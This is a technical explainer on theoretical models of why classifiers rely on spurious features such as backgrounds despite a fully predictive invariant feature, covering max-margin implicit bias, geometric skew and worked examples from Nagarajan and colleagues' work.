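# Why learners adopt spurious features when an invariant feature is available: theoretical models

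## Background: features, shifts and margins

A learned classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into classes. It can go wrong by relying on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training examples but stops doing so later. The usual illustration is telling cows from camels in photographs. Most photographs of cows are taken on grass, and most photographs of camels on sand. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that trains on such photographs and then fails on easy pictures of cows on beaches, because it has learned, roughly, to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

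Their thought experiment has an empirical origin. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow on a pasture "cow" with confidence 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and no animal. Their main experiment used camera traps, fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A classifier got 19% of images wrong at the locations where it had trained and 41% wrong at new ones. New locations differ in lighting as well as scenery, so these error rates measure a general failure to transfer, and the background probably accounts for a large part of it.

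Training can produce a classifier that identifies cows by the background, even though a cow's shape is enough to identify it on grass or on a beach. Collecting more photographs does not solve the problem, because grazing cows will still be standing in grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes this point about very large datasets in general. The problem also occurs outside images. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent that had learned to search the web whenever a certain text cue appeared still searched when the cue was next to a mathematics question. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, still describe the precise mechanism behind such shortcuts as not fully understood.

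### Features, groups and shifts

The mathematical models in this field reduce the photograph to two parts. The input is $x = (x_{\text{inv}}, x_{\text{sp}})$ and the label is $y$, with $y = +1$ for a cow and $y = -1$ for a camel. The animal's shape is described by $x_{\text{inv}}$, which may be a long list of numbers. The background is a single number, $x_{\text{sp}}$, which is $+B$ for grass and $-B$ for sand. The scale $B$ sets how large the background signal is compared with the rest of the input. The agreement rate $p$ is the probability that $x_{\text{sp}}$ has the same sign as $y$. If 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground, $p = 0.95$. Most of this notation comes from *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020).

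Shape is the invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in training and in every setting where someone might test the classifier. Background is the spurious feature. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation does exist in the training data. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when one does not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Other papers use "core" or "stable" for invariant, and "shortcut" for spurious. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) treat "shortcut" and "spurious" as near-synonyms in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

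Training examples whose background agrees with their label (cows on grass, camels on sand) form the majority group, and the rest form the minority group. A distribution shift is any difference between the processes that generate the training and test examples. The relevant shift here is a change in $p$ while the animals keep their shapes. In the most severe case, $p$ falls to 0 and every cow stands on sand.

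Average accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. A classifier that uses only the background gets every majority example right and every minority example wrong, so with $p = 0.95$ it scores 95% on average. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, with one group for each pairing of a label and a spurious attribute. Their Waterbirds dataset, made of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes, has four groups, the smallest with 56 of the 4,795 training images.

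| Task | Spurious attribute | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: water bird or land bird | Background | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: blond or dark hair | Gender | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI: does one sentence follow from another | Negation words | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These networks scored at least 99.9% on the training images in every group, including the smallest. So they had fitted the exceptions, but in a way that did not generalize to new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also reports that training accuracy on minority groups was often perfect, while accuracy on new examples from those groups was consistently poor.

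### Linear classifiers, loss and margin

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_{\text{inv}} \cdot x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}}\, x_{\text{sp}}.$$

The model classifies $x$ as "cow" if $f(x)$ is positive and "camel" if it is negative. (Many papers add a constant term, which is not needed here.) This model is useful because $w_{\text{sp}}$ measures how much it relies on the background. Suppose $B = 1$ and the shape of some cow contributes $+1.5$. With $w_{\text{sp}} = 1$, the output is 2.5 on grass and 0.5 on sand, and both classifications are right. With $w_{\text{sp}} = 2$, the output is 3.5 on grass and $-0.5$ on sand, so the model misclassifies the cow on sand as a camel. Weight on the background therefore causes errors only once $w_{\text{sp}}B$ exceeds what the shape contributes.

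The margin of an example is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the classifier gets the example right. The usual training objective, the logistic loss, depends on the margin alone:

$$\text{loss} = \ln\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right).$$

The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 3.05 at a margin of $-3$. Standard training minimizes the average loss over all the examples by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each example pulls the weights along $y x$ with strength $1/(1 + e^{y f(x)})$. The strength is 0.5 at margin 0 and about 0.05 at margin 3, so an example that the classifier already gets right by a wide margin has little further effect on the weights.

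The data are linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every training example a positive margin. Doubling such weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best, and gradient descent increases the weights without limit. Their size is measured by the weight norm $\|w\|$, the square root of the sum of their squares; weights of 3 and 4 have norm 5. Only the direction of the weights matters for classification, because doubling them all does not change any prediction. Many directions separate the same data, and they can give different predictions for a cow on sand.

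Which one does gradient descent find? Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier. This is the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y f(x) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example.}$$

An example's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by $\|w\|$, so the smallest-norm $w$ that gives every example a margin of at least 1 also gives the widest empty strip between the classes. For example, suppose there is one feature, with two cows at 2 and 5 and two camels at $-2$ and $-4$. The smallest sufficient weight is 0.5, which gives margins of 1, 2.5, 1 and 2. The cow at 2 and the camel at $-2$ determine this weight, and the other two animals could be further from the boundary without changing it.

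The proof depends on the exponential in the loss. Late in training all margins are large, and an example with margin 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with margin 10, so the closest examples determine almost all of the weight updates. The wide strip therefore results from the training procedure rather than from an explicit term in the objective. Such a preference for some of the many solutions that fit the data is called an implicit bias. Soudry and colleagues give two qualifications that matter later. First, convergence is very slow. For almost every dataset the remaining gap shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Second, the result applies to gradient descent on linear models. Other optimizers, such as the widely used Adam, have other biases, and for deep networks the proof covers only a restricted case.

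### When the invariant feature is itself unreliable

In the oldest explanation of spurious features, which uses none of the concepts above, the shape does not fully determine the label. The background then carries extra information about the label, and the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses it.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a task with exactly this property. They gave images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Even someone who reads every digit correctly will match the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training set and 90% in a second, but only 10% in the test set.

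A stripped-down version shows what training should find. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Let shape be right 75% of the time and colour 90%, with independent errors. Of 1,000 training images, on average:

- 675 have both shape and colour right
- 225 have only colour right
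- 75 have only shape right
- 25 have neither right

The two features agree on 700 images and are right on 675 of them. They disagree on 300, where colour is right on 225 and shape on 75. The best yes-or-no rule is therefore to always follow colour, which gets 900 images right. Following shape would get 750 right.

The logistic loss also rewards well-judged confidence, and so the best predictor does not throw shape away. The output that minimizes the loss is the logarithm of the odds. With both features coded as $+1$ or $-1$ this comes to

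$$f(x) = 1.10\, x_{\text{inv}} + 2.20\, x_{\text{sp}},$$

where 1.10 is $\ln 3$, from the 75:25 odds of shape, and 2.20 is $\ln 9$, from the 90:10 odds of colour. Its average training loss is 0.277. Colour alone achieves 0.325 and shape alone 0.562. Now reverse the colours, so that they are right 10% of the time. The combined predictor falls to 10% accuracy and its loss rises to 1.70, well above the 0.69 of a predictor that always outputs zero. The shape-only predictor stays at 75% and 0.562.

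Real networks behave much like this. Arjovsky and colleagues' standard network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A rule that used only colour would have scored 85% on the pooled training sets and 10% in the test, so the network relied mostly on colour, but it also used shape to some extent and probably memorized some individual images. The same kind of network, shown the digits in grey, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test.

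The colour-following network found a nearly optimal predictor for the data it had, and more data from the same source would only reinforce its use of colour, so this is not a failure of learning. Hermann and colleagues allow for this in their measurements by counting as bias only the reliance on a shortcut beyond what a statistically optimal classifier would show.

The explanation also fits some practical problems well. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, include in their definition of a spurious feature that it carries information about the target in training that the core feature lacks. They used statistics of optimization problems to predict how often one algorithm beats another. A model with all the statistics explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test problems, but only 23% after the problems' values were rescaled in a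 way that leaves both algorithms' behaviour unchanged. A model limited to statistics that the rescaling cannot affect explained 45% both times. The extra information in the other statistics accounts for the difference between 45% and 85% on ordinary problems, so minimizing training error strongly favours using it.

### Where this explanation stops

The more reliable the shape is, the less reason there is to use colour. The table below repeats the two-bit calculation, with colour still right 90% of the time.

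| Shape alone is right | Best weight on shape | Best weight on colour | Loss with shape alone | Loss with both | Decides when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.20 | 0.562 | 0.277 | Colour |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.325 | 0.179 | Neither |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.20 | 0.056 | 0.039 | Shape |
| 100% | Grows without limit | Makes no difference | 0 | 0 | Shape |

At 99% the best predictor still gives colour some weight, but its decisions always follow shape, so reversing the colours does not reduce its accuracy. At 100% colour adds no information. Nagarajan and colleagues make the same argument for continuous features. If each feature equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise, the best weight on each is inversely proportional to its noise variance. (Their paper prints one over the standard deviation, which looks like a mistake.) As the noise in the invariant feature shrinks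 to zero, the other feature's weight becomes negligible by comparison.

How often the invariant feature is perfect depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast images labelled by people looking at them, where the picture nearly determines the label, with X-rays labelled by the result of a later biopsy. The older explanation may well apply to the X-rays, but it explains little about cows and camels or most of the standard test cases. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and the hair determines it in CelebA. Once the classifier has that feature, the background or the gender adds no information about the label, and the best predictor for the training distribution is also the best one after any shift in the spurious feature.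 Standard networks still scored 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA in their worst groups.

In the last row of the table, the shape feature is perfect, so the data are separable and the loss can approach zero along many directions, some with no weight on colour and some with a good deal. Minimizing the loss therefore no longer determines how much weight colour receives, which now depends on the training examples, the model and the path that gradient descent takes. The following sections cover theoretical models of these factors under conditions that make the invariant feature as easy to use as possible.

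## Tasks in which the invariant feature is enough

A classifier can fail on new data for many uninteresting reasons. The pictures may be too blurred to show the animal, or the test animals may be of breeds missing from the training set. Nagarajan and colleagues removed such reasons one by one to find out whether anything deeper makes a classifier use the background. They defined a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks, in which the learner has every chance to succeed, and looked for the failures that remained.

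### Five conditions for an easy task

An easy-to-learn task meets these conditions:

1. The invariant feature is fully predictive. Some classifier that uses only $x_{\text{inv}}$ makes no errors in any setting.
2. The distribution of $x_{\text{inv}}$ is the same in every setting.
3. Given the label, $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $x_{\text{sp}}$ are independent. Among camels, the background gives no hint of the exact shape.
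4. The spurious feature is a single number, and in training it takes only the values $+B$ and $-B$.
5. The learner receives $x_{\text{inv}}$ and $x_{\text{sp}}$ as separate inputs.

Each condition rules out a simpler cause of failure. When the invariant feature fully predicts the label, the learner can't fail for the reason given in the previous section, where the background carries information that a noisy shape lacks.

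A classifier that ignores the background can still fail if the distribution of shapes changes. Suppose the true rule is "cow if $x_{\text{inv}}$ is above $-0.5$", but the training set has only clear cases, with cows at 2 and 3 and camels at $-2$ and $-3$. The max-margin boundary is at 0. If the test set has only hard cases, with cows at $-0.4$ and camels at $-0.6$, the classifier labels every animal a camel.

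Conditional independence rules out training sets in which the background compensates for an indistinct shape. Suppose that cows with an indistinct shape (0.4) always stand on grass (+0.6), that cows with a distinct shape (1.6) always stand on sand ($-0.6$), and that camels have the same values with opposite signs. Shape alone can give every example a margin of 1, but it needs a weight of 2.5. Because $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$ equals the label for every training example, weights of 1 and 1 also give a margin of 1, with a norm of only 1.41. The max-margin classifier has those weights, and it misclassifies an indistinct cow on sand, since $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$.

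The two-valued background excludes the case where many weak clues add up to a strong one. Nagarajan and colleagues added a second layer of 784 pixels to images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each added pixel agreed with the label 55% or 60% of the time, depending on the training set. Even at 55%, a majority vote of 784 independent pixels is right on more than 99% of images, so there is effectively almost no minority group. When every added pixel disagreed with the label at test time, the network's accuracy fell to zero.

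The least obvious requirement is that the features arrive as separate inputs. Suppose the learner receives $x_{\text{inv}}$ and the sum $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, with $x_{\text{inv}} = y$ and a background of $\pm 0.5$. The sum always has the same sign as the label, even if the background is unrelated to the label, and the max-margin classifier puts weight 0.8 on the first input and 0.4 on the sum. It then misclassifies a cow whose background drops to $-4$. Nagarajan and colleagues produced a similar failure with CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a line to one colour channel of every image, whatever its class, and brightened the line at test time. A ResNet, a common type of deep image network, lost at least about 27 percentage points of accuracy. When they blanked out the photograph in that channel and trained with only the line there, brightening it did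 not reduce accuracy. The requirement is slightly weaker than it looks, because gradient descent on a linear model behaves the same way if all the inputs are rotated together.

Simplicity is also unlikely to explain why learners use the background in these tasks. A linear boundary on the shape is enough to solve them, whereas a classifier based on the background is no simpler and misclassifies the minority group.

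### Where gradient descent ends up

Since the shape alone separates the classes, the max-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies. More exactly, they proved that the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin solution and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\ln \ln t$. The result holds for any starting weights and any small enough fixed step size. As $\ln t$ grows, the remainder matters less and less, and the direction of $w(t)$ approaches that of $\hat{w}$.

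The proof uses the fact that the examples closest to the decision boundary dominate late in training, so almost every update is eventually a positive combination of them. The weights are their starting values plus the sum of all the updates, and the starting values become negligible, so the direction of the weights is also such a combination. This condition identifies the max-margin solution, in which the weights are a positive combination of the examples with margin exactly 1 and no example has a smaller margin.

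The process is slow because the weight grows more slowly as the loss shrinks. For example, consider the exponential loss $e^{-y f(x)}$, which is nearly the same as the logistic loss at large margins. With a single example at $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and very small steps, the weight grows at rate $e^{-w}$, which equals the loss. This gives $w = \ln(1+t)$ and a loss of $1/(1+t)$. In general the loss falls like $1/t$, while the error in the direction falls only like $1/\ln t$. If $\hat{w}$ and the remainder both have length 1, it takes about $10^{43}$ steps before the remainder is only 1% as long as $\hat{w} \ln t$.

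Bao (2026) proved in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* that rough alignment comes much sooner, but the guarantee is modest. If all inputs have length at most 1 and the closest example lies 0.1 from the max-margin boundary, the proof only brings the weights to within about 72 degrees of the max-margin direction, even for a favourable dataset. The weights aligned more closely in Bao's simulations, but a tiny training loss does not guarantee that a classifier is close to the max-margin direction.

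### The four-point dataset

Nagarajan and colleagues apply the theorem to the simplest easy-to-learn task. The shape is one number equal to the label, $x_{\text{inv}} = y$. The background is $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise, where $0.5 \le p < 1$. A training set of any size contains only four distinct points: a cow on grass, a cow on sand, a camel on grass and a camel on sand.

After multiplication by the label, a camel on sand is the same as a cow on grass, so the four points impose only two constraints:

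$$w_{\text{inv}} + B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad \text{(majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad \text{(minority)}.$$

Adding the two constraints gives $w_{\text{inv}} \ge 1$. The squared norm $w_{\text{inv}}^2 + w_{\text{sp}}^2$ is therefore at least 1, and it equals 1 only at $w = (1, 0)$, which satisfies both constraints. So the max-margin classifier gives the background zero weight.

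Putting weight on the background here increases the weight needed on the shape. When $B = 1$, a shape weight of 0.8 and a background weight of 0.2 still give the majority a margin of 1, but the minority's margin is only 0.6. If the background weight stays at 0.2, the shape weight has to rise to 1.2 to bring the minority's margin back to 1, compared with a shape weight of 1 when the background has no weight.

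Neither $p$ nor $B$ appears in the solution. In the slides for a talk on this work, Nagarajan and colleagues draw 45 majority and 5 minority examples of each animal, but one minority example in a million would give the same solution. The spurious weight stays at zero as the agreement rate $p$ rises, until the minority constraint vanishes at $p = 1$ and the solution jumps to $(1, B)/(1 + B^2)$, or $(0.5, 0.5)$ when $B = 1$.

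The training labels alone do not determine which classifier is learned in this example, because any weights with $w_{\text{inv}} > B|w_{\text{sp}}|$ classify all four points correctly. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, using a version with features coded as 0 and 1. Every classifier in the corresponding range is perfect on every training environment, so adding more environments, each with its own agreement rate, does not narrow the choice. The implicit bias toward a wide margin does narrow it, although Ahuja and colleagues warn that this works in the small example and not in general.

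Spurious weight is also less harmful with these four points than with real data. If the test backgrounds stay at $\pm B$, the test points are the same four as in training, so any classifier that fits the training points also classifies the test points correctly. Spurious weight does harm only if the background becomes stronger than it was in training. With $w = (1, 0.5)$ and $B = 1$, a cow on a background of $-3$ gets an output of $-0.5$ and is misclassified. This is why the background is restricted to two values only in training. In real photographs, a reversed background comes with an animal that the classifier has never seen, and if the animal's shape gives only a small positive output, it may not outweigh the background.

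### Failures that should not happen

Based on the four-point dataset, a classifier trained on an easy task should not rely on the background as long as there are a few exceptions, but in experiments, classifiers still relied on it.

For their main linear experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9. They turned each image into 50,000 numbers by multiplying its pixels by random weights and setting negative results to zero. With this many numbers per image, a linear classifier can separate training sets of up to 6,400 images. They then added a "background" of $+100$ or $-100$, about a tenth of the length of the rest of the input. They chose it according to the label, not the particular digit. In the test, the background always disagreed with the label.

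Test accuracy fell gradually as the training agreement rate rose from 0.5 to 1. Slow convergence cannot explain the drop, because the classifier was the max-margin classifier itself. Two classes of CIFAR10, prepared in the same way, gave similar results.

The same group tested a deep network on all ten classes of CIFAR10. They drew coloured lines through the middle of each image, using a different pattern for each class. Half of the training images in each class had their own class's pattern, and the rest had one of the other nine at random. A ResNet scored 84.6% on new images with lines distributed as in training, and 72.5% when the lines no longer correlated with the class. It lost 12 percentage points because it relied on the lines, even though they didn't match the class in half of the training images and the object was visible in all of them.

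This is weaker evidence than the digits provide. A person can name the object in most CIFAR10 pictures, but this network misclassified 15% of them even with the lines present. When it could not recognize the object, the lines provided extra information about the label, so the older explanation from the previous section may account for part of the drop.

A smaller experiment avoids this difficulty. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier on survey data about people's habits and measurements to tell lower from higher levels of obesity. Trained on the original data, it classified all 729 test cases correctly and put almost no weight on whether the person preferred public transport. They then picked a training set in which that preference agreed with the obesity class for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The new max-margin classifier scored 99.5% on test cases where the two agreed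 but 57.2% where they disagreed, even though the other features were demonstrably sufficient for a linear classifier. The task is not perfectly easy, however, because the other features include preferences for cars, motorbikes, bicycles or walking, which are not independent of a preference for public transport.

Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the uneven geometry of real shapes and to finite training time, both of which the four points and the limit theorem leave out.

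### Are the conditions too artificial?

Real photographs do not meet all five conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues admit that keeping the distribution of shapes fixed may look unrealistic, since the mix of cows and camels would vary from place to place. They reply that relaxing a condition only makes it easier for standard training to fail. If a classifier fails even when all the conditions hold, the cause must be something that harder tasks can also have. They add that any method meant to cope with distribution shift should at least solve these tasks.

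This argument seems right, but it justifies the conditions only as a way to find causes of failure. It doesn't show how much each cause contributes in practice. Most of a real classifier's errors might come from entangled inputs or a change in the animals, with the subtler causes adding little. Nagarajan and colleagues also expect many other kinds of failure in deep networks on complicated tasks.

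They consider full predictivity the most important condition, and it is also one of the more realistic ones. Ahuja and colleagues, like Arjovsky and colleagues, expect it to hold for most data labelled by people, except where the object is blurred and the labeller may also rely on the background.

Many people also doubt that harmful spurious correlations are common outside constructed tasks, because models that do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data as well on common benchmarks. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes much of this pattern to averaging over mixed test examples, and identifies coherent subsets of the benchmarks in which it does not hold.

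The linear classifier is probably a bigger simplification than any of the five conditions. It is given the shape as an input, whereas a deep network has to learn to detect shape from pixels and may learn the background sooner or better. LaBonte and Muthukumar consider linear models useful for understanding spurious correlations, but they chose to analyse a nonlinear network directly so that their theory would cover feature learning.

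## Uneven geometry: why the widest margin uses the spurious feature

In the four-point dataset, all the animals are equally easy to recognize by shape. In real photos, one cow may stand side-on in good light while another is half hidden behind a fence. A classifier that uses only shape has to give even the hardest training example a margin of 1. Nagarajan and colleagues showed that if the majority group contains harder examples than the minority group, the max-margin classifier can do better by also using the background.

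### A wider margin from a tilted boundary

Suppose that every majority animal has an indistinct shape, with $x_{\text{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = 2y$, and every minority animal has a distinct one, with $x_{\text{inv}} = 4y$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = -2y$. The max-margin classifier must satisfy

$$w_{\text{inv}} + 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad \text{(majority)}, \qquad 4w_{\text{inv}} - 2w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \quad \text{(minority)}.$$

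Without the background, a classifier needs a shape weight of 1 to give the majority the required margin of 1. The minority's margin is then 4. The classifier can therefore lower the shape weight and use the background to keep the majority's margin at 1. Both changes reduce the minority's margin, but it can fall by 3 and still meet the requirement.

| Shape weight | Background weight | Majority margin | Minority margin | Squared norm |
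|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

The weights in the last row are even smaller, but they put the minority examples exactly on the boundary, so the max-margin solution is (0.4, 0.3). Its norm is half that of the shape-only solution, so the empty strip between the classes is twice as wide. It classifies the whole training set correctly, but it misclassifies an animal with an indistinct shape on the wrong ground. At $x_{\text{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = -2y$, its margin is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, while the shape-only classifier gives a margin of 1.

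How uneven do the shapes have to be? Put the minority at $x_{\text{inv}} = my$ and the backgrounds at $\pm B$. If the background is strong enough for both constraints to bind, the solution has

$$B\,w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

The weight on the spurious feature is zero at $m = 1$, as in the four-point dataset, and positive for any larger $m$. The classifier misclassifies an indistinct animal on the wrong ground only when $m$ exceeds 3, so mild unevenness adds some spurious weight but causes no errors.

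### Norms that grow with the data

To describe such unevenness when the shape is a long list of numbers, Nagarajan and colleagues compare two sets of weights that use only the invariant feature. The first, $w_{\text{all}}$, has the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The second, $w_{\text{min}}$, has the smallest norm that gives every minority-group example that margin. Geometric skew is the gap between the two norms. In the example above, $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ is 0.25 and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is 1.

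Adding training examples can never reduce the norm needed to fit them, because each example adds a constraint, but it doesn't always increase the norm. In the four-point dataset, the norm is 1 however many examples there are. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm does increase in real datasets. It kept growing as they fitted max-margin classifiers to larger samples of the handwritten digits, in the 50,000-number form described earlier, and it also grew for two classes of CIFAR10 and for the obesity survey. In the survey, the spurious feature's weight was 0.008 of the total norm when they trained on the original data, and 0.12 on the sample with only 10 minority examples.

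The explanation depends on this growth, which Nagarajan and colleagues assume. They suspect it occurs because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples, but leave the question to future work.

A simple example illustrates their guess. Suppose 2% of all animals have an indistinct shape ($x_{\text{inv}} = y$) and the rest a distinct one ($x_{\text{inv}} = 4y$), regardless of background, and a training set has 95 majority examples and 5 minority examples. The majority group includes at least one indistinct animal with probability 85%, and the minority group with probability 10%. In about 77% of such training sets, the majority group therefore has at least one indistinct animal and the minority group has none. The max-margin weights are then the (0.4, 0.3) found above, because the distinct majority animals lie outside the margin and do not affect the solution. Shape and background are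 independent given the label in this population, so the skew arises only because a larger group is more likely to include a rare hard case.

With a hundred times as much data, the minority group would have 500 examples and would almost certainly include an indistinct animal, so the solution would return to (1, 0). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) reports this effect in a simulation where every shape is at least 0.1 from the true boundary. In small samples, the closest minority example was much further away, and its distance settled at 0.1 as the samples grew.

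Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* that whether more data removes geometric skew depends on how the hard examples are distributed. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9, so the bigger group extends well beyond the smaller one. For draws spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the corresponding values are about 0.98 and 0.9998, a negligible difference.

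Chaudhuri and colleagues modelled each combination of label and background as a group of examples with its own centre and the same distribution of noise around it. They proved that if the majority groups extend further than the minority groups by more than about twice the size of the background signal, the max-margin classifier converges to the one that would be ideal without the minority groups. If the difference becomes negligible compared with the background signal, the classifier converges to the invariant one. This result shows which distributions of examples lead to a harmful skew, which Nagarajan and colleagues left out. The model is not quite an easy-to-learn task, because its background is noisy rather than two-valued, and with normally distributed noise the shape does not fully determine the label outside the training set.

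Chaudhuri and colleagues also studied real images and found that the main feature a trained network extracts from Waterbirds has long tails in every group. When they discarded majority examples until the groups were equal in size and refitted the network's last layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. These gains fit the geometric explanation, but equalizing the groups also removes the difference in their sizes, which can by itself cause a learner to put weight on the spurious feature.

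### The theorem

Nagarajan and colleagues' Theorem 1 turns the norm gap into limits on the spurious weight. Write $\kappa = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and $c = 1/(2B\|w_{\text{all}}\|)$. For any easy-to-learn task, the full version of the theorem gives

$$\max\left(1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa + c^2},\ 0\right) \le B\,w_{\text{sp}} \le \min\left(\frac{1}{\kappa} - 1,\ B\|w_{\text{all}}\|\right).$$

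The lower bound requires the minority's norm to be less than about half the norm needed for the majority, while the upper bound requires only that it be no larger. The correction $c$ is small if the background signal is strong or if fitting the data by shape alone takes a large norm. The simpler version in the body of the paper sets $B = 1$ and leaves out $c$.

The lower bound comes from a classifier that doubles $w_{\text{min}}$ and gives the background a weight of $1/B$. The background adds 1 to each majority margin and subtracts 1 from each minority margin, which doubling $w_{\text{min}}$ has raised to at least 2. Every example therefore has a margin of at least 1, as long as $w_{\text{min}}$ puts no majority example on the wrong side. The precise theorem adds this requirement to the definition of $w_{\text{min}}$ for the lower bound, which made little difference to the norm on the digits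 and CIFAR10. The squared norm of this classifier is $4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2 + 1/B^2$, so the max-margin classifier's squared norm cannot be larger than that.

A classifier with too little spurious weight would exceed that limit on the norm. The background adds at most $B w_{\text{sp}}$ to any margin, so the shape weights must supply the remaining $1 - B w_{\text{sp}}$ for every example. Their norm must then be at least $(1 - B w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, and comparing the two norms gives the lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$. This argument yields $\kappa^2$ under the square root. The printed theorem has $\kappa$ instead, which is correct but weaker, since $\kappa$ is at most 1.

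The upper bound comes from the minority examples, whose margins the background lowers by $B w_{\text{sp}}$. The shape weights must therefore give these examples margins of at least $1 + B w_{\text{sp}}$, which requires a norm of at least $(1 + B w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. The total norm cannot exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, because the shape-only solution is always available.

The table below gives the bounds on $B w_{\text{sp}}$ when $c$ is negligible, and the exact value in the two-feature example, where $\kappa = 1/m$.

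| $\kappa$ | Lower bound as printed | Lower bound from the proof | Exact value, two features | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the agreement rate $p$ approaches 1, the minority group shrinks, $\kappa$ falls towards 0, and the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the background then lowers a majority example's margin by $2B w_{\text{sp}}$, or about 2, so an example with a margin of 1 ends up at $-1$, a severe failure that the four-point dataset could not produce.

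At the other extreme, $p$ approaches 0.5 and the groups become equally large. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$ then becomes comparable to $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, so the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero. This is only roughly right, because fitting half of a dataset may need a noticeably smaller norm than fitting all of it. If the norm grew with the square root of the number of examples, $\kappa$ would be 0.71 and the upper bound would still allow a spurious weight of 0.41. The actual weight is probably much smaller, since neither group is systematically harder, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Nagarajan and colleagues say the bounds are meant to show the effect of the skew and are not numerically tight.

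### Removing the skew

If the minority's spare margin causes the problem, requiring a larger margin on minority examples should solve it. Nagarajan and colleagues propose multiplying each minority margin by a constant below 1 before finding the widest margin. In the worked example, a constant of 1/4 cancels the unevenness exactly and gives weights of (1, 0). They specify a "sufficiently small" constant, but it can be too small. With 1/8, the solution is $(1.8, -0.4)$, which relies on the background in the opposite direction. The method also requires knowing which examples belong to the minority.

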